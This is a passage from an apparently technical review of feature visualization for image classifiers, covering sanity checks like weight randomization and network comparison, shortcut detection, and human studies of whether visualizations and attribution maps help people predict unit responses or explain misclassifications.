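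If the target is "junco", the unchanged photograph from the fully randomized network shows a perfectly realistic junco, so it would score better on class similarity than the accentuations from the trained network.

Basic VITAL would fail the first step of this check for class outputs. On ResNet50, its loss compares activations only up to the last block, but the logits come from one further layer, $Wg(x)+b$, whose parameters $W$ and $b$ don't appear in the loss. Randomizing both would therefore produce an identical visualization from the same random start, even though the network could no longer classify images correctly.

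The same is true if someone retrains only that last layer. If one version of $W$ gave the boat logit a large weight on water and another gave it large weights on the hull and sail, the two classifiers would make different mistakes, but VITAL would produce the same boat image for both. Relevance weights would remove this weakness because they are computed from the logit and depend on $W$. MACO, DeepInversion and the Fourier recipe all include the logit or a classification loss in their objective, so their images should also change with $W$.

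Görgün and colleagues don't report a weight randomization test. Randomizing the earlier layers would still be useful because the outcome is harder to predict. The team found that matching only ResNet50's early blocks reproduces mostly colors and textures, and that deeper blocks add shape and structure. If a random network reproduced the colors and textures equally well, a viewer should treat them as properties of the reference photographs.

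### Keeping the prior and changing the network

A random network differs from a trained one in every respect, so a method can pass the randomization check and still be insensitive to the differences that matter. A stricter control compares two trained networks, $f$ and $g$, that recognize the same class by different features. Let $V(f,R,s)$ be the visualization of $f$ with references or prior $R$ and random start $s$, and compute

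$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\; d\big(V(f,R,s),\,V(g,R,s')\big)}{\mathbb{E}\; d\big(V(f,R,s),\,V(f,R,s')\big)}$$

where $d$ is a distance in the features of a third network and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random starts. If $\rho$ is close to 1, changing the network makes no more difference than starting again from different noise. People could run a version of the test without any distance by sorting a mixed pile of images into those from $f$ and those from $g$.

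The experiments with VITAL's references did the reverse. Görgün and colleagues kept ResNet50 fixed and changed the photographs:

- When they added photographs from other classes to the references, CLIP recognized fewer of the visualizations.
- When they chose references without regard to class or activation, the visualizations lost coherence.
- When they sorted the photographs of a class into ten clusters and made a visualization from 50 photographs near each cluster, the results spread across the different kinds of image in that class.

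They present these results as signs of robustness and variety, and CLIP does recognize VITAL's images made with 20 wrong references more often than MACO's. But the network was the same throughout, so the references caused all of these changes. The loss of coherence shows that basic VITAL has no target without suitable references.

They also tried CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. CLIP correctly classified 78.30% of VITAL's images and 11.40% of the Fourier images, compared with 10% for guessing. This shows that VITAL works with another dataset, but the references again came from the target classes.

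The paper shows VITAL's images of the same classes for several networks side by side. This is close to the right comparison, but the paper doesn't measure how much the images differ, and nobody knows which features should differ between those networks.

A diffusion method has come closer to passing. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, as the same fixed prior for two classifiers. They started from the prompt "a photograph of a" plus the class name, then adjusted the generator's starting noise and text inputs to maximize

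$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x)$$

where $p_f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ gives class $y$. Whatever the generator adds that raises both probabilities equally cancels out.

In one comparison, $f$ was a vision transformer trained to resist adversarial examples and $g$ was an ordinary one. The generated objects kept their shapes, but their surfaces became smooth and cartoon-like, and the ordinary network's confidence dropped to zero. These changes in the images agree with earlier findings that robust networks rely more on shape.

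In another comparison, $f$ was CLIP and $g$ was a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The images for "waffle iron" showed waffles, and those for "wooden spoon" showed a spoon on a wooden table. Augustin and colleagues searched a large collection of real pictures for similar scenes and found that CLIP made the same mistakes on them. This is much better evidence than realism, because the generated images led to a correct prediction about photographs.

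However, the subtraction can hide a shortcut that both classifiers share. If both recognize boats by water, water raises both probabilities, and the resulting image may not show it. The comparison requires a second network without the suspected shortcut, which may be hard to find because most available classifiers were trained on ImageNet.

A starting image needs a similar control. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends feature visualization to features inside diffusion models. Its search begins from a prior obtained by steering, which means amplifying the feature while the model generates an image. According to the paper, steering shows a feature's effects rather than what activates it. Comparing the final image with the steered one would show how much the optimization added.

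### Visualizing a known shortcut

Even a large $\rho$ doesn't prove that a method shows the right features. Two networks' visualizations could contain different color noise while the visible object in both came from the references. The remaining control is to visualize a unit with a known shortcut and check whether the shortcut appears.

Recent diffusion methods have used Salient ImageNet, in which people labeled the features of an ImageNet classifier as core or spurious for each class. Augustin and colleagues generated images that maximize and minimize a ResNet50 neuron labeled as spurious for "fiddler crab", and the images linked the neuron to sand. The generator could easily have drawn a crab, so the appearance of sand is evidence for the method. But people chose the label by looking at heat maps and altered images, so it is less certain than a shortcut that researchers trained into the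 network.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) used the same dataset with a different prior. A language model fills in the blanks of a text prompt, Stable Diffusion draws the prompt, and the classifier's gradients adjust the choice of words. The method needs none of the classifier's training data, but Stable Diffusion was itself trained on photographs. Words are also a restrictive prior, because the prompt can easily include "sand", but there may be no suitable word for a curtain fold that resembles a truck's side panel.

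In one study, 100 people compared the generated images with heat maps of the classifier's attention. They found DEXTER's images more similar in concept, and those from an older diffusion method more similar in shape, texture and color. Carnemolla and colleagues take this as evidence that the images align with the regions the classifier uses. However, the comparison measures whether two explanations agree, and both could be wrong about what caused the classifier's decision.

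The boat example comes from an experiment that didn't use a generator. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied concept directions in ResNet50. To find a direction for "car", they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the activations of 50 images with cars from those of 50 without. They suspected that such probes learn an object's surroundings as well as the object itself.

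To check, they collected 50 images without cars that the probe had mistaken for cars, and trained a second probe with those images as the positive examples and no cars in its training data. Over 148 concepts, probes trained this way identified the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

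They then visualized the directions with the Fourier recipe. The ordinary car direction produced road segments and vegetation, and so did the direction from the mistakes. Next they removed the shared part,

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - (v \cdot v_{\text{fp}})\,v_{\text{fp}}$$

where $v$ is the ordinary direction and $v_{\text{fp}}$ the one from the mistakes, both of length 1. At the average similarity of 0.62, this removes $0.62^2 \approx 38\%$ of the squared length of $v$. The roads and vegetation became much less prominent.

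The result was similar for boats. Visualizations from a probe trained with object outlines showed less water around boats than those from the ordinary probe, and the same method reduced the roads around cars and the grass or hay around horses. The network and the prior were the same in each comparison, so the differences came from the probe directions. This is good evidence that the Fourier recipe can show a shortcut even though it does poorly on class similarity. However, the comparisons were judged by eye and covered only a handful of concepts. The shortcut also belongs to the probe, so we don't know whether ResNet50's own class logits depend on it.

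The recipe also failed to reveal another shortcut in the same study. Attribution maps showed that the probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect whether the sky was visible. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that other visualization methods don't easily reveal this. This is probably because the recipe shifts, rotates and crops the image at every step, which suppresses any pattern that works only in one position. Repeating the optimization without those transformations would test this explanation, though the result might be too noisy to interpret.

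## Do visualizations help people predict what activates a unit?

A person who has learned from a visualization what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to a new photograph. The simplest test is a forced choice, in which the person sees reference images for a unit and then picks which of two new images activates it more. Guessing is right 50% of the time. The task works even for units that have no name, and the network's activations determine the right answer, so nobody has to judge whether an answer like "metal shutters" is close enough to "truck".

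### Photographs as reference images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first test of whether visualizations help people predict what activates units inside a network. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it very little on the other. Between them were two photographs from ImageNet's validation set, one with a very high response and one with a very low one. The reference images were either Fourier visualizations or other photographs from the same two extremes.

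The researchers intended the photographs only as a baseline, but people did better with them than with the visualizations. The margins in this table are two standard errors.

| Experiment | References | Photographs | Synthesized images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (10 people) | nine high, nine low | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Second (23 people) | nine high, nine low | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second (23 people) | one high | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% (65% in the abstract) |

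Without reference images, people were close to chance, so the synthesized images did help. But people were also more confident in their correct answers with photographs than with synthesized images, and gave them about 3.7 seconds faster. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Photographs helped more even on channels selected because their visualizations looked especially clear.

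The size of the gap is less certain. With the same layout, the gap grew from 10 points in the first experiment to 19 in the second, almost entirely because accuracy with synthesized images fell from 82% to 72%.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that people do worse with synthesized images because the network processes them differently from photographs. This is plausible, but their path similarity results are for class logits, while Borowski and colleagues tested channels in earlier layers. Comparing path similarity with human accuracy on the same units would test the explanation better.

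Another possible reason is that the photographs have more in common with the query than the feature the channel detects. If a channel responds to water, its nine strongest photographs and the strongly activating query may all show boats. Someone who wrongly concludes that the channel detects boats will still choose correctly. A synthesized image that accurately shows water alone looks less like the query than those photographs do.

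Borowski and colleagues considered the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage as explanations when the queries are also photographs. They replied that explanations are mainly meant to help us understand how units behave on natural inputs. This seems to justify using photographs as queries, but it leaves open whether people identified the feature or only matched similar scenes.

### Covering part of a photograph

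In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made both choices from one photograph so that participants couldn't answer by matching scenes. The photograph strongly activated a unit, and the researchers covered part of each copy with a square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it lowered the unit's response most in one copy and where the response stayed highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more, where the important part was still visible.

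The main experiment used 50 crowd workers for each of five kinds of references. Each worker completed 18 main trials on units from nine layers of InceptionV1.

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine Fourier visualizations | 67 ± 4% (68% in the abstract) |
| Nine photographs, five photographs with four visualizations, or photographs blurred except for the important patch | 66–67% |

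All the references helped compared with none, but the differences among them were not significant. People should have done better with visualizations than with photographs if optimization isolated what activates a unit, as Olah and colleagues argue, and people could see it. The lack of a significant difference is fairly strong evidence against this benefit of the Fourier recipe, at least on InceptionV1.

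Participants were 60% accurate without references, so this task needs a control group. A participant can beat chance by assuming that the main object matters more than the background. The researchers tested two such rules, neither of which uses any information about the unit. Choosing the copy that left the main object visible was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied region.

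To compare tasks with different baselines, suppose that the references reveal the answer on a share $k$ of trials and that people otherwise do as well as the control group. Then

$$k = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy with references and $b$ the accuracy without them. For visualizations in the occlusion task, $k = (0.67-0.60)/0.40 \approx 0.18$, or about one trial in six. In the first experiment of Borowski and colleagues, with a baseline of about 50%, $k$ was 0.64 for visualizations and 0.84 for photographs. People therefore learned much more about which photographs excite a unit than about which part of a photograph does so.

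Careless answers probably don't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers. The change of participants doesn't explain why photographs lost their advantage either, because photographs again beat visualizations when the team repeated the original task with crowd workers.

The square may have limited people's accuracy because its fixed size and shape could cover only part of the feature, or cover other things as well. People tended to be more accurate when the unit's responses to the two copies differed more. But they did no better with reference photographs that were blurred everywhere except the most important patch than with ordinary photographs, which suggests a deeper problem. Many of these units may respond to patterns that people can't easily recognize in a new image, even when shown where the pattern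 is in an example.

### Larger and newer networks

These two studies used InceptionV1, a network from 2014. Newer networks classify images more accurately and might also have units that are easier to understand. For example, a larger network could have separate units for features that a smaller one has to combine in one unit.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the original forced-choice task. They compared nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two were first trained on 400 million captioned images. For each network, they picked 84 units at random, and 30 people judged each unit under each condition. The full study covered 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

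With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. People did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on InceptionV1. A network's accuracy on ImageNet didn't predict how well people understood its units from photographs, but with synthesized images there was some sign that more accurate networks were harder to understand. The researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of about 10 points, so the study could have missed smaller effects of scale.

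Photographs helped people predict what activates a unit better than synthesized images did on all seven networks where the researchers tested both. They didn't synthesize images for the two vision transformers because they found no method they trusted. For the other networks, they tuned the procedure separately for each unit and required the synthesized images to activate it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset, so weak activation can't explain the poor results.

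Synthesized images from a robust ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those from the ordinary version, which fits the results of the monkey experiments. But even for the robust network, photographs were much more helpful than synthesized images.

People's confidence was also a less reliable guide to their accuracy with synthesized images. Confident answers were more often right than unconfident ones for almost every network with photographs, but for two networks at most with synthesized images. This is a problem for debugging, because users can't judge whether an insight is right by how convincing it feels.

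The most important result may be how quickly accuracy fell when the task became harder. The researchers repeated the experiment on two networks with query images from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses instead of the very top. A photograph at that percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with synthesized images. One possible explanation is that a unit responds to different things at different strengths, so references from the top don't show what activates it at the 99th percentile. The distribution of responses had a single peak with a smooth tail, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

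All these tests examine one unit at a time, so they could miss features that a network encodes across several units. Fel's 2025 text, which again reports MACO's human study, calls for a parallel experiment with meaningful directions instead of individual neurons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) covers directions, but it uses a model of human judgments, rather than people, to make the choices.

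### MACO's images of class outputs

Fel and colleagues used the occlusion task to test MACO on class outputs. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance, which left 174. Each person saw either MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, Fourier images or no visualization. Everyone completed 57 trials, one for each combination of 19 classes and three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer). The classes included Nile crocodile, hot dog, obelisk and broccoli.

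The researchers first followed the original procedure for placing the squares in a pilot study with 42 people. The control group was right 83% of the time because the square that barely affected the response often covered only background, which made the answer obvious. In the main study, the researchers placed that square on an object of another class in the photograph or on a different part of the same object.

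They analyzed the log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is the accuracy. This table shows how much each visualization raised the log-odds above the control group's. The Fourier value is MACO's value minus the reported difference between the two. The last column shows the accuracy each effect would give if the control group's accuracy were 60%.

| Visualization | Increase in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy if the control were 60% |
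|---|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| Fourier | 0.26 | 1.3 | 66% |

People did significantly better with either version of MACO than with Fourier or no visualization. They did slightly better without the mask than with it, but that difference was not significant.

The difference between Fourier and no visualization was not significant either, but Fourier images probably help a little. The estimated difference was 0.26 with a standard error of 0.13, which is borderline on its own and not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 2021 occlusion study found that Fourier images helped, and its estimate was nearly the same, since its rise from 60% to 67% is an increase of 0.30 in log-odds.

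MACO's effect is two to three times as large, which makes this the best evidence that a better image prior can make visualizations more useful to people. However, the MACO study had no group that saw photographs from the dataset. Photographs helped about as much as Fourier images in the 2021 study, so MACO might help more than photographs in this task. Only a direct comparison could establish that, because the two studies used different networks, units and squares.

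The study also lacked a group that saw only the class name. Someone who knows that the unit is the output for "broccoli" can choose the copy in which the broccoli is still visible. A MACO image may have helped mainly because people recognized the vegetable in it. That would confirm that the images are recognizable, but a name is much easier to provide than a visualization. Trials in which both squares covered parts of the same object would be more informative, because people can't tell from the name "crocodile" whether the network relies more on the head or the tail.

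Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks while the Fourier method doesn't. The statistical model behind the table assumes that each kind of visualization has the same effect for all three networks. Allowing the effects to differ between networks barely changed the AIC (a score that penalizes extra complexity, where lower is better), which was 11,482 instead of 11,481. The study therefore gives little evidence that MACO's advantage is larger for deeper networks.

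The vision transformer was the hardest network to predict, with log-odds of a correct prediction 0.49 lower than for ResNet50 and 0.35 lower than for VGG16. These averages include the control group, so harder query pairs might account for some of the difference.

### Accentuated photographs

*Feature Accentuation* tested a more local kind of prediction. A unit may respond strongly to two photographs that have little in common. If one is the top dataset example, it does little to explain why the unit responds to the other. An accentuation of the other photograph might explain more.

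The researchers selected 50 units at random from mixed4e, a late middle layer of InceptionV1. For each unit, they prepared the images as follows:

1. They ran ImageNet's validation set through the network and took the image region with the largest response as the dataset example.
2. They chose a target from the regions with the 1,000 largest responses, out of 2.45 million by the paper's count. The target was the one least similar to the dataset example, according to the cosine similarity of their activations in mixed4e.
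3. They accentuated the target for 100 steps, with the penalty applied in an earlier layer, mixed3a.
4. For the wrong answer, they found the region most similar to the target that didn't activate the unit at all.
5. For the right answer, they found the region with the largest response whose similarity to the target was within 0.05 of the wrong answer's.

Participants saw either the dataset example, the accentuation or no explanation, and chose which of the two final regions activated the unit more. Both regions were about equally similar to the target across the whole layer, so participants couldn't find the answer from general resemblance alone. This improves on the original task, and the control group's accuracy suggests that the change worked.

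| Explanation | Participants | Mean accuracy | Printed standard error | Units on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
| Dataset example | 97 | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuation | 98 | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

The effects are small. By the earlier formula, accentuations revealed the answer on about 16% of trials and dataset examples on about 11%. The last column shows that having no explanation worked best for more units than dataset examples did. The column adds up to 53 for 50 units, presumably because of ties.

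The groups add up to 293 people, although the text gives a total of 298. That discrepancy is too small to matter much, but the standard errors are a more serious problem. The binomial error for a single unit with 98 answers and an accuracy of 58.4% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.584 \times 0.416}{98}} = 4.98\%$$

which is exactly the printed value. The other two errors match the same formula. The table therefore gives the uncertainty for one unit next to an average over 50 units. If every participant answered all 50 trials, the binomial error for the average would be only about 0.7 points. That smaller figure is also unsuitable for drawing conclusions about other units, because it leaves out how much units differ. An appropriate error would use the spread of accuracy across the 50 units.

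The paper reports that accentuations led to better predictions "on average across features" ($p = .021$, two-sample t-test). The sentence doesn't name the comparison group, but the surrounding text suggests it is dataset examples. The printed errors would give $p \approx .7$ against dataset examples and $p \approx .25$ against no explanation, so neither comparison can produce the reported value.

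We can narrow down the possibilities by calculating how much accuracy would have to vary within each group to produce the reported value. For a difference $\Delta$ between two groups of size $n$, the required standard deviation is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{t\sqrt{2/n}}$$

where $t \approx 2.34$ corresponds to $p = .021$. The test could have used either the 50 units or the roughly 98 people in each group as its data points.

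| Accentuation compared with | Difference | Required spread across units | Required spread across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset examples | 2.5 points | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |
| No explanation | 8.1 points | 17 points | 24 points |

Random variation alone would make measured accuracy vary by about 5 points between units and 7 points between people. A spread of 5.3 points across units would mean that the units hardly differed in difficulty. That is hard to believe, since a pilot for the nine-network study by Zimmermann and colleagues found standard deviations of 15 points. A spread of 24 points across people also seems far too large when everyone's accuracy is close to chance.

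That leaves two plausible readings. If the test was across units, as the paper's wording suggests, it probably compared accentuation with no explanation, and the advantage over dataset examples would have no significance test. If the test was across people, it probably compared accentuation with dataset examples, but the result would apply only to these 50 units. Publishing the accuracy for each unit under each condition would settle the question.

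The selection of images also favored accentuation. The target was the strong activator least like the dataset example, and both choices resembled the target. An accentuation starts from the target, so it begins much closer to the choices than the dataset example does. This selection is reasonable for showing that a single top example can be a poor guide to other photographs. But in practice, someone could look for a dataset example that resembles the puzzling photograph.

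Two more groups would make the comparison stronger. One would see the unaltered target with a label saying that it activates the unit, which would show whether the accentuation adds anything to the photograph. The other would see the strongly activating photograph closest to the target. Either photograph might help people as much as an accentuation does, with almost no computation.

### Class outputs and errors

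All of these experiments except MACO's tested units inside networks. Someone who can predict when a channel responds to ribbed texture still doesn't know how much that channel contributes to the truck logit. The prediction tasks therefore support claims about units more directly than claims about the network's final answer.

Even perfect predictions for class outputs wouldn't be enough to explain an error. In a forced choice between two photographs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the person judges whether

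$$f_u(x_1) > f_u(x_2)$$

for one unit $u$. The network labeled the barber shop a truck because

$$f_{\text{truck}}(x) > f_{\text{barber shop}}(x)$$

for one photograph $x$. If we added 10 to the truck logit for every image, every forced choice about that logit would have the same answer, but many more photographs would be classified as trucks. A person could learn to rank photographs perfectly by their truck logit and still be unable to say which ones the network would misclassify.

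Another limitation is that the query images are the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. Each class makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet, so even if every truck ranks above every other photograph on the truck logit, about nine in ten photographs in the top 1% show something else. Photographs that the network mistakes for trucks are likely to be in this range, where synthesized images barely helped people in the nine-network study. That study didn't test class outputs, so the same drop might not occur for them, but success with the very strongest photographs is weak evidence that a visualization would help with the barber shop.

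The occlusion task is closer to debugging because participants must judge which part of a photograph matters. It could measure whether people expect the truck logit to fall when the curtain in the barber shop is covered, but not whether they know what the network mistook the curtain for. Explaining an error therefore requires a different test. Borowski and colleagues noticed a similar gap in their own experiment. They were often surprised that participants had chosen the right photograph, and they couldn't tell how the participants had done it.

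## Do visualizations help people explain a misclassified image?

A conventional visualization of the truck class shows the same ideal truck regardless of which misclassified photograph someone is trying to understand. *Feature Accentuation* presents its method as better for explaining errors because it starts from the misclassified photograph. The method exaggerates the wrongly predicted class in that photograph until the viewer can "share in the model's hallucination".

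### The curtain and the arrows

The evidence for the claim is a small gallery of misclassified photographs. The researchers accentuated each photograph toward the class the network had predicted. They then hid the changes outside the relevant regions with a map from Grad-CAM, an attribution method based on the gradients and activations of a late convolutional layer. In the barber shop photograph, the wrinkled curtain becomes the side of a truck. In another photograph, the network mistook archery for a chainsaw. According to the caption, the arrows' orange tips resemble the saw's handle and their gray shafts resemble its blade.

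Both explanations are easy to believe, but the pictures were selected, and readers know from the captions what to look for. Someone who has just read "saw blade" will probably find one among the arrows. The paper's human experiment doesn't resolve this, because its questions were about units in a middle layer, not errors.

An accentuation can also add false evidence to a photograph, like the school bus that appeared on the iguana. The amount of change can be misleading too, because a photograph that already shows a feature perfectly is at a local maximum and hardly changes, while an unrelated photograph changes a great deal.

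The attribution mask is the paper's remedy, and it depends on how the map is scaled. Most heat maps stretch their own values to fill the color range, so even a trace of "school bus" in the iguana would glow brightly. The researchers instead compare each value with those from a large set of photographs. The visibility of a region with attribution $u$ is

$$m(u) = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{u - P_1}{P_2 - P_1}\right)\right)$$

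where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are two percentiles of the attributions in the whole set, chosen by the user. Suppose that the strongest "school bus" attribution in the iguana photograph is 0.02, and that $P_1 = 0.3$. An ordinary heat map would show that spot at full strength, but this mask hides it.

The mask works well for the iguana image because the network detected no bus in it. It helps less with a real misclassification, where the wrong class has the highest logit and so the mask will usually leave some region visible. Accentuation will then draw the wrong class in that region, whatever caused the error.

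The drawing could mislead a viewer even when it appears in the right place. Suppose two features of the curtain raise the truck logit: color, with a weight of 1, and ribs, with a weight of 3. The curtain has a color value of 4 and a rib value of 0.5, so color contributes 4 to the logit and ribs 1.5. Gradient ascent follows the weights instead of the contributions, so it strengthens the ribs three times as fast as the color. The viewer concludes that the ribs caused the error, although the color contributed more.

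The mask also hides part of the image after optimization, so people see a different picture from the one that was optimized. Its truck logit could be lower than that of the full accentuation. Running the masked picture through the network would be an easy way to check.

### Four outcomes

People who say that an explanation "helps with errors" may have any of four outcomes in mind. For the barber shop, they are:

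- **Guessing the wrong label.** Shown the photograph and several class names, the person picks "truck".
- **Naming the cause.** The person says that the curtain's folds looked like a truck's side, and the truck logit does fall when someone smooths out the folds.
- **Predicting the next similar error.** The person expects the network to mistake a pleated awning for a truck too, but not a shop with a flat blind.
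- **Feeling that the error makes sense.** The person looks at the accentuated curtain and says, "Now I see it."

Each can happen without the others. Someone might guess "truck" because the shop's shape resembles a van, without noticing the curtain. Another person might find the curtain explanation convincing even though the network had responded to the shop's striped pole.

Someone debugging a network already knows the wrong label, so guessing it has no practical value. Researchers use the guess as an indirect test of whether an explanation shows how the network reached its answer. The test is a poor one for any method that draws the predicted class. An accentuation toward "truck" could reveal the label simply by looking like a truck. The school bus drawn on the iguana would reveal the target class just as well, even though the iguana contained no evidence for a school bus.

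### Guessing the wrong label from attribution maps

The best-controlled guessing study, *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), tested attribution maps rather than synthesized images. Crowd workers saw photographs that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified, along with the correct labels. They knew the classifier was wrong and had to pick its answer from five class names. The other four names were drawn at random from the rest of ImageNet, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

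One group also saw five attribution maps for each photograph. Three of the maps blacked out everything except the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the image. The others came from Grad-CAM and from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the photograph. The comparison group saw only the photograph. (The paper confusingly calls the group with the maps the control group.)

In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with maps and 81% without them. Most workers took part in both conditions, but each condition used a different set of 100 photographs. The mix of errors also differed between the sets. For example, the network had confused similar-looking classes in 47 of the photographs shown without maps and 28 of those shown with them. This difference doesn't explain the result, because the gap is still about 8 percentage points after adjusting both conditions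 to the same mix of errors.

The second, stricter experiment used the same 200 new photographs in both conditions, with 42 workers in one condition and 63 different workers in the other. Shen and Huang sorted the errors into five types by eye.

| Apparent reason for the error | Photographs | Accuracy with maps | Accuracy without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
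| It named another object in the photograph | 20 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| It confused two similar-looking classes | 112 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| It relied on the surroundings | 18 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| The ImageNet label was itself wrong | 6 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| All errors | 200 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Maps again made people less accurate, and nearly all of the net loss came from confusions between similar-looking classes. This may be because the wrong options were chosen at random. A worker who picks whichever of the five names best fits the photograph will often be right without knowing anything about the network, and maps that black out half the object make that harder. The study shows that these maps, shown together, don't help people guess the label, but people may still have learned something about which parts of the image the network used.

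The barber shop error seems closest to the type in which the network used only part of the object. Shen and Huang's example of this type is a restaurant dome that resembles a rickshaw's canopy. Maps raised accuracy slightly for this type in both experiments, but neither increase was significant.

### Showing what the network perceived

Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2022), in *Perception Visualization*, tested something closer to a feature visualization. They trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct photographs from the activations in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. If the classifier mistakes a neon sign for a television, the reconstruction should look more like a television than the photograph does. The explanation shows the reconstruction only where Grad-CAM finds relevant regions:

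$$p = (1 - m) + m\,y$$

Here $y$ is the reconstruction, $m$ is the Grad-CAM map with values from 0 to 1, and a pixel value of 1 is white. Like feature accentuation, the method is meant to show what the network detected as well as where. It isn't activation maximization, because it doesn't maximize any unit's response.

The researchers recruited students through university mailing lists. Forty saw perception visualizations and 58 saw Grad-CAM maps, each next to the original photograph. Everyone answered the same 30 questions about what the classifier had predicted, without knowing which predictions were wrong. The options were four class names and "I just can't tell".

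| Explanation | Accuracy on 14 errors | Accuracy on 16 correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8.3 ± 1.3% | 95.9 ± 0.7% |
| Perception visualization | 35.0 ± 3.0% | 75.5 ± 2.5% |

The improvement on errors is large and highly significant, but 35% is only 10 points above random guessing among the four names. The Grad-CAM group scored far below chance because its members mostly named what was really in the photograph. People shown no explanation would probably do the same, but the study had no such group.

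General confusion can't explain the whole improvement. Suppose that people with perception visualizations answered at random on a share $g$ of the questions and otherwise named the object in the photograph. To score 75.5% on correct predictions, they would need $1 - 0.75g = 0.755$, so $g \approx 0.33$. Their random answers would then give them only about 8% on the errors.

However, people may have learned only that the prediction was wrong. The options included the labels of objects in the photograph, with random classes filling any gaps. Someone who realized that the classifier had erred could rule out the visible objects and guess among the remaining names. They would be right at least a third of the time, which is roughly the observed accuracy. Telling everyone which predictions were wrong, as Shen and Huang did, would separate noticing an error from identifying the class the network predicted.

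Over all 30 questions, the two groups scored similarly, 57% with perception visualizations and 55% with Grad-CAM. People would predict better overall with perception visualizations only if the classifier were wrong on more than about 43% of images. Giulivi and colleagues recommend them mainly for examining errors, which is reasonable. More people abandoned the survey with perception visualizations, perhaps because the reconstructions were blurry, so those who finished it may have been unusually patient.

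The decoder is a learned image prior, so it could have added the television itself. To test this, the researchers trained another decoder on 8,000 ImageNet photographs instead of the original collection. The reconstructions kept their main features, which suggests that those features came from the classifier's activations. Like many such checks, this one relies on readers comparing a few images by eye.

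### Predicting the next decision

A stricter test removes the explanation before asking the question. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) did this so that an explanation could not score well by revealing the answer. The study recruited 1,150 people across three scenarios and kept 723 after screening. All the explanations were attribution maps.

Participants studied five photographs with the network's predictions, then predicted its answer for seven new photographs without any explanation. They did this three times. While studying, some participants also saw one of six kinds of attribution map, and a baseline group saw only the photographs and predictions. Another group saw maps of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the network, to control for the possibility that any map would make people pay more attention. Each group had about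 30 people per scenario.

In one scenario, the network told huskies from wolves by the image background. In another, it distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The scenario about errors used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confuses. Half of its predictions there were wrong, so knowing the animals well did not help. The last column gives the best method's accuracy divided by the baseline's, averaged over the three rounds.

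| Scenario | Baseline accuracy by round | Best maps | Accuracy with them by round | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 55.7, 66.2, 62.9% | Grad-CAM | 77.6, 85.7, 84.1% | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 70.1, 76.8, 78.6% | Gradient maps | 83.2, 88.7, 82.4% | 1.13 |
| Foxes | 58.8, 62.2, 58.8% | Gradient maps | 61.7, 60.2, 58.2% | 1.00 |

Attribution maps clearly helped with the huskies and the leaves, but no method beat the baseline for the foxes. Grad-CAM, the best method for huskies, had a ratio of only 0.90. The irrelevant maps had ratios between 0.94 and 1.02, so extra attention doesn't explain the successes.

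The fox result doesn't rule out a small benefit. With 30 people giving 21 answers each, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of at least 5 points. The task may also have been too hard, since the baseline group did no better in the last round than in the first. Because the score combines errors with correct predictions, we can't tell from it whether people predicted the errors any better.

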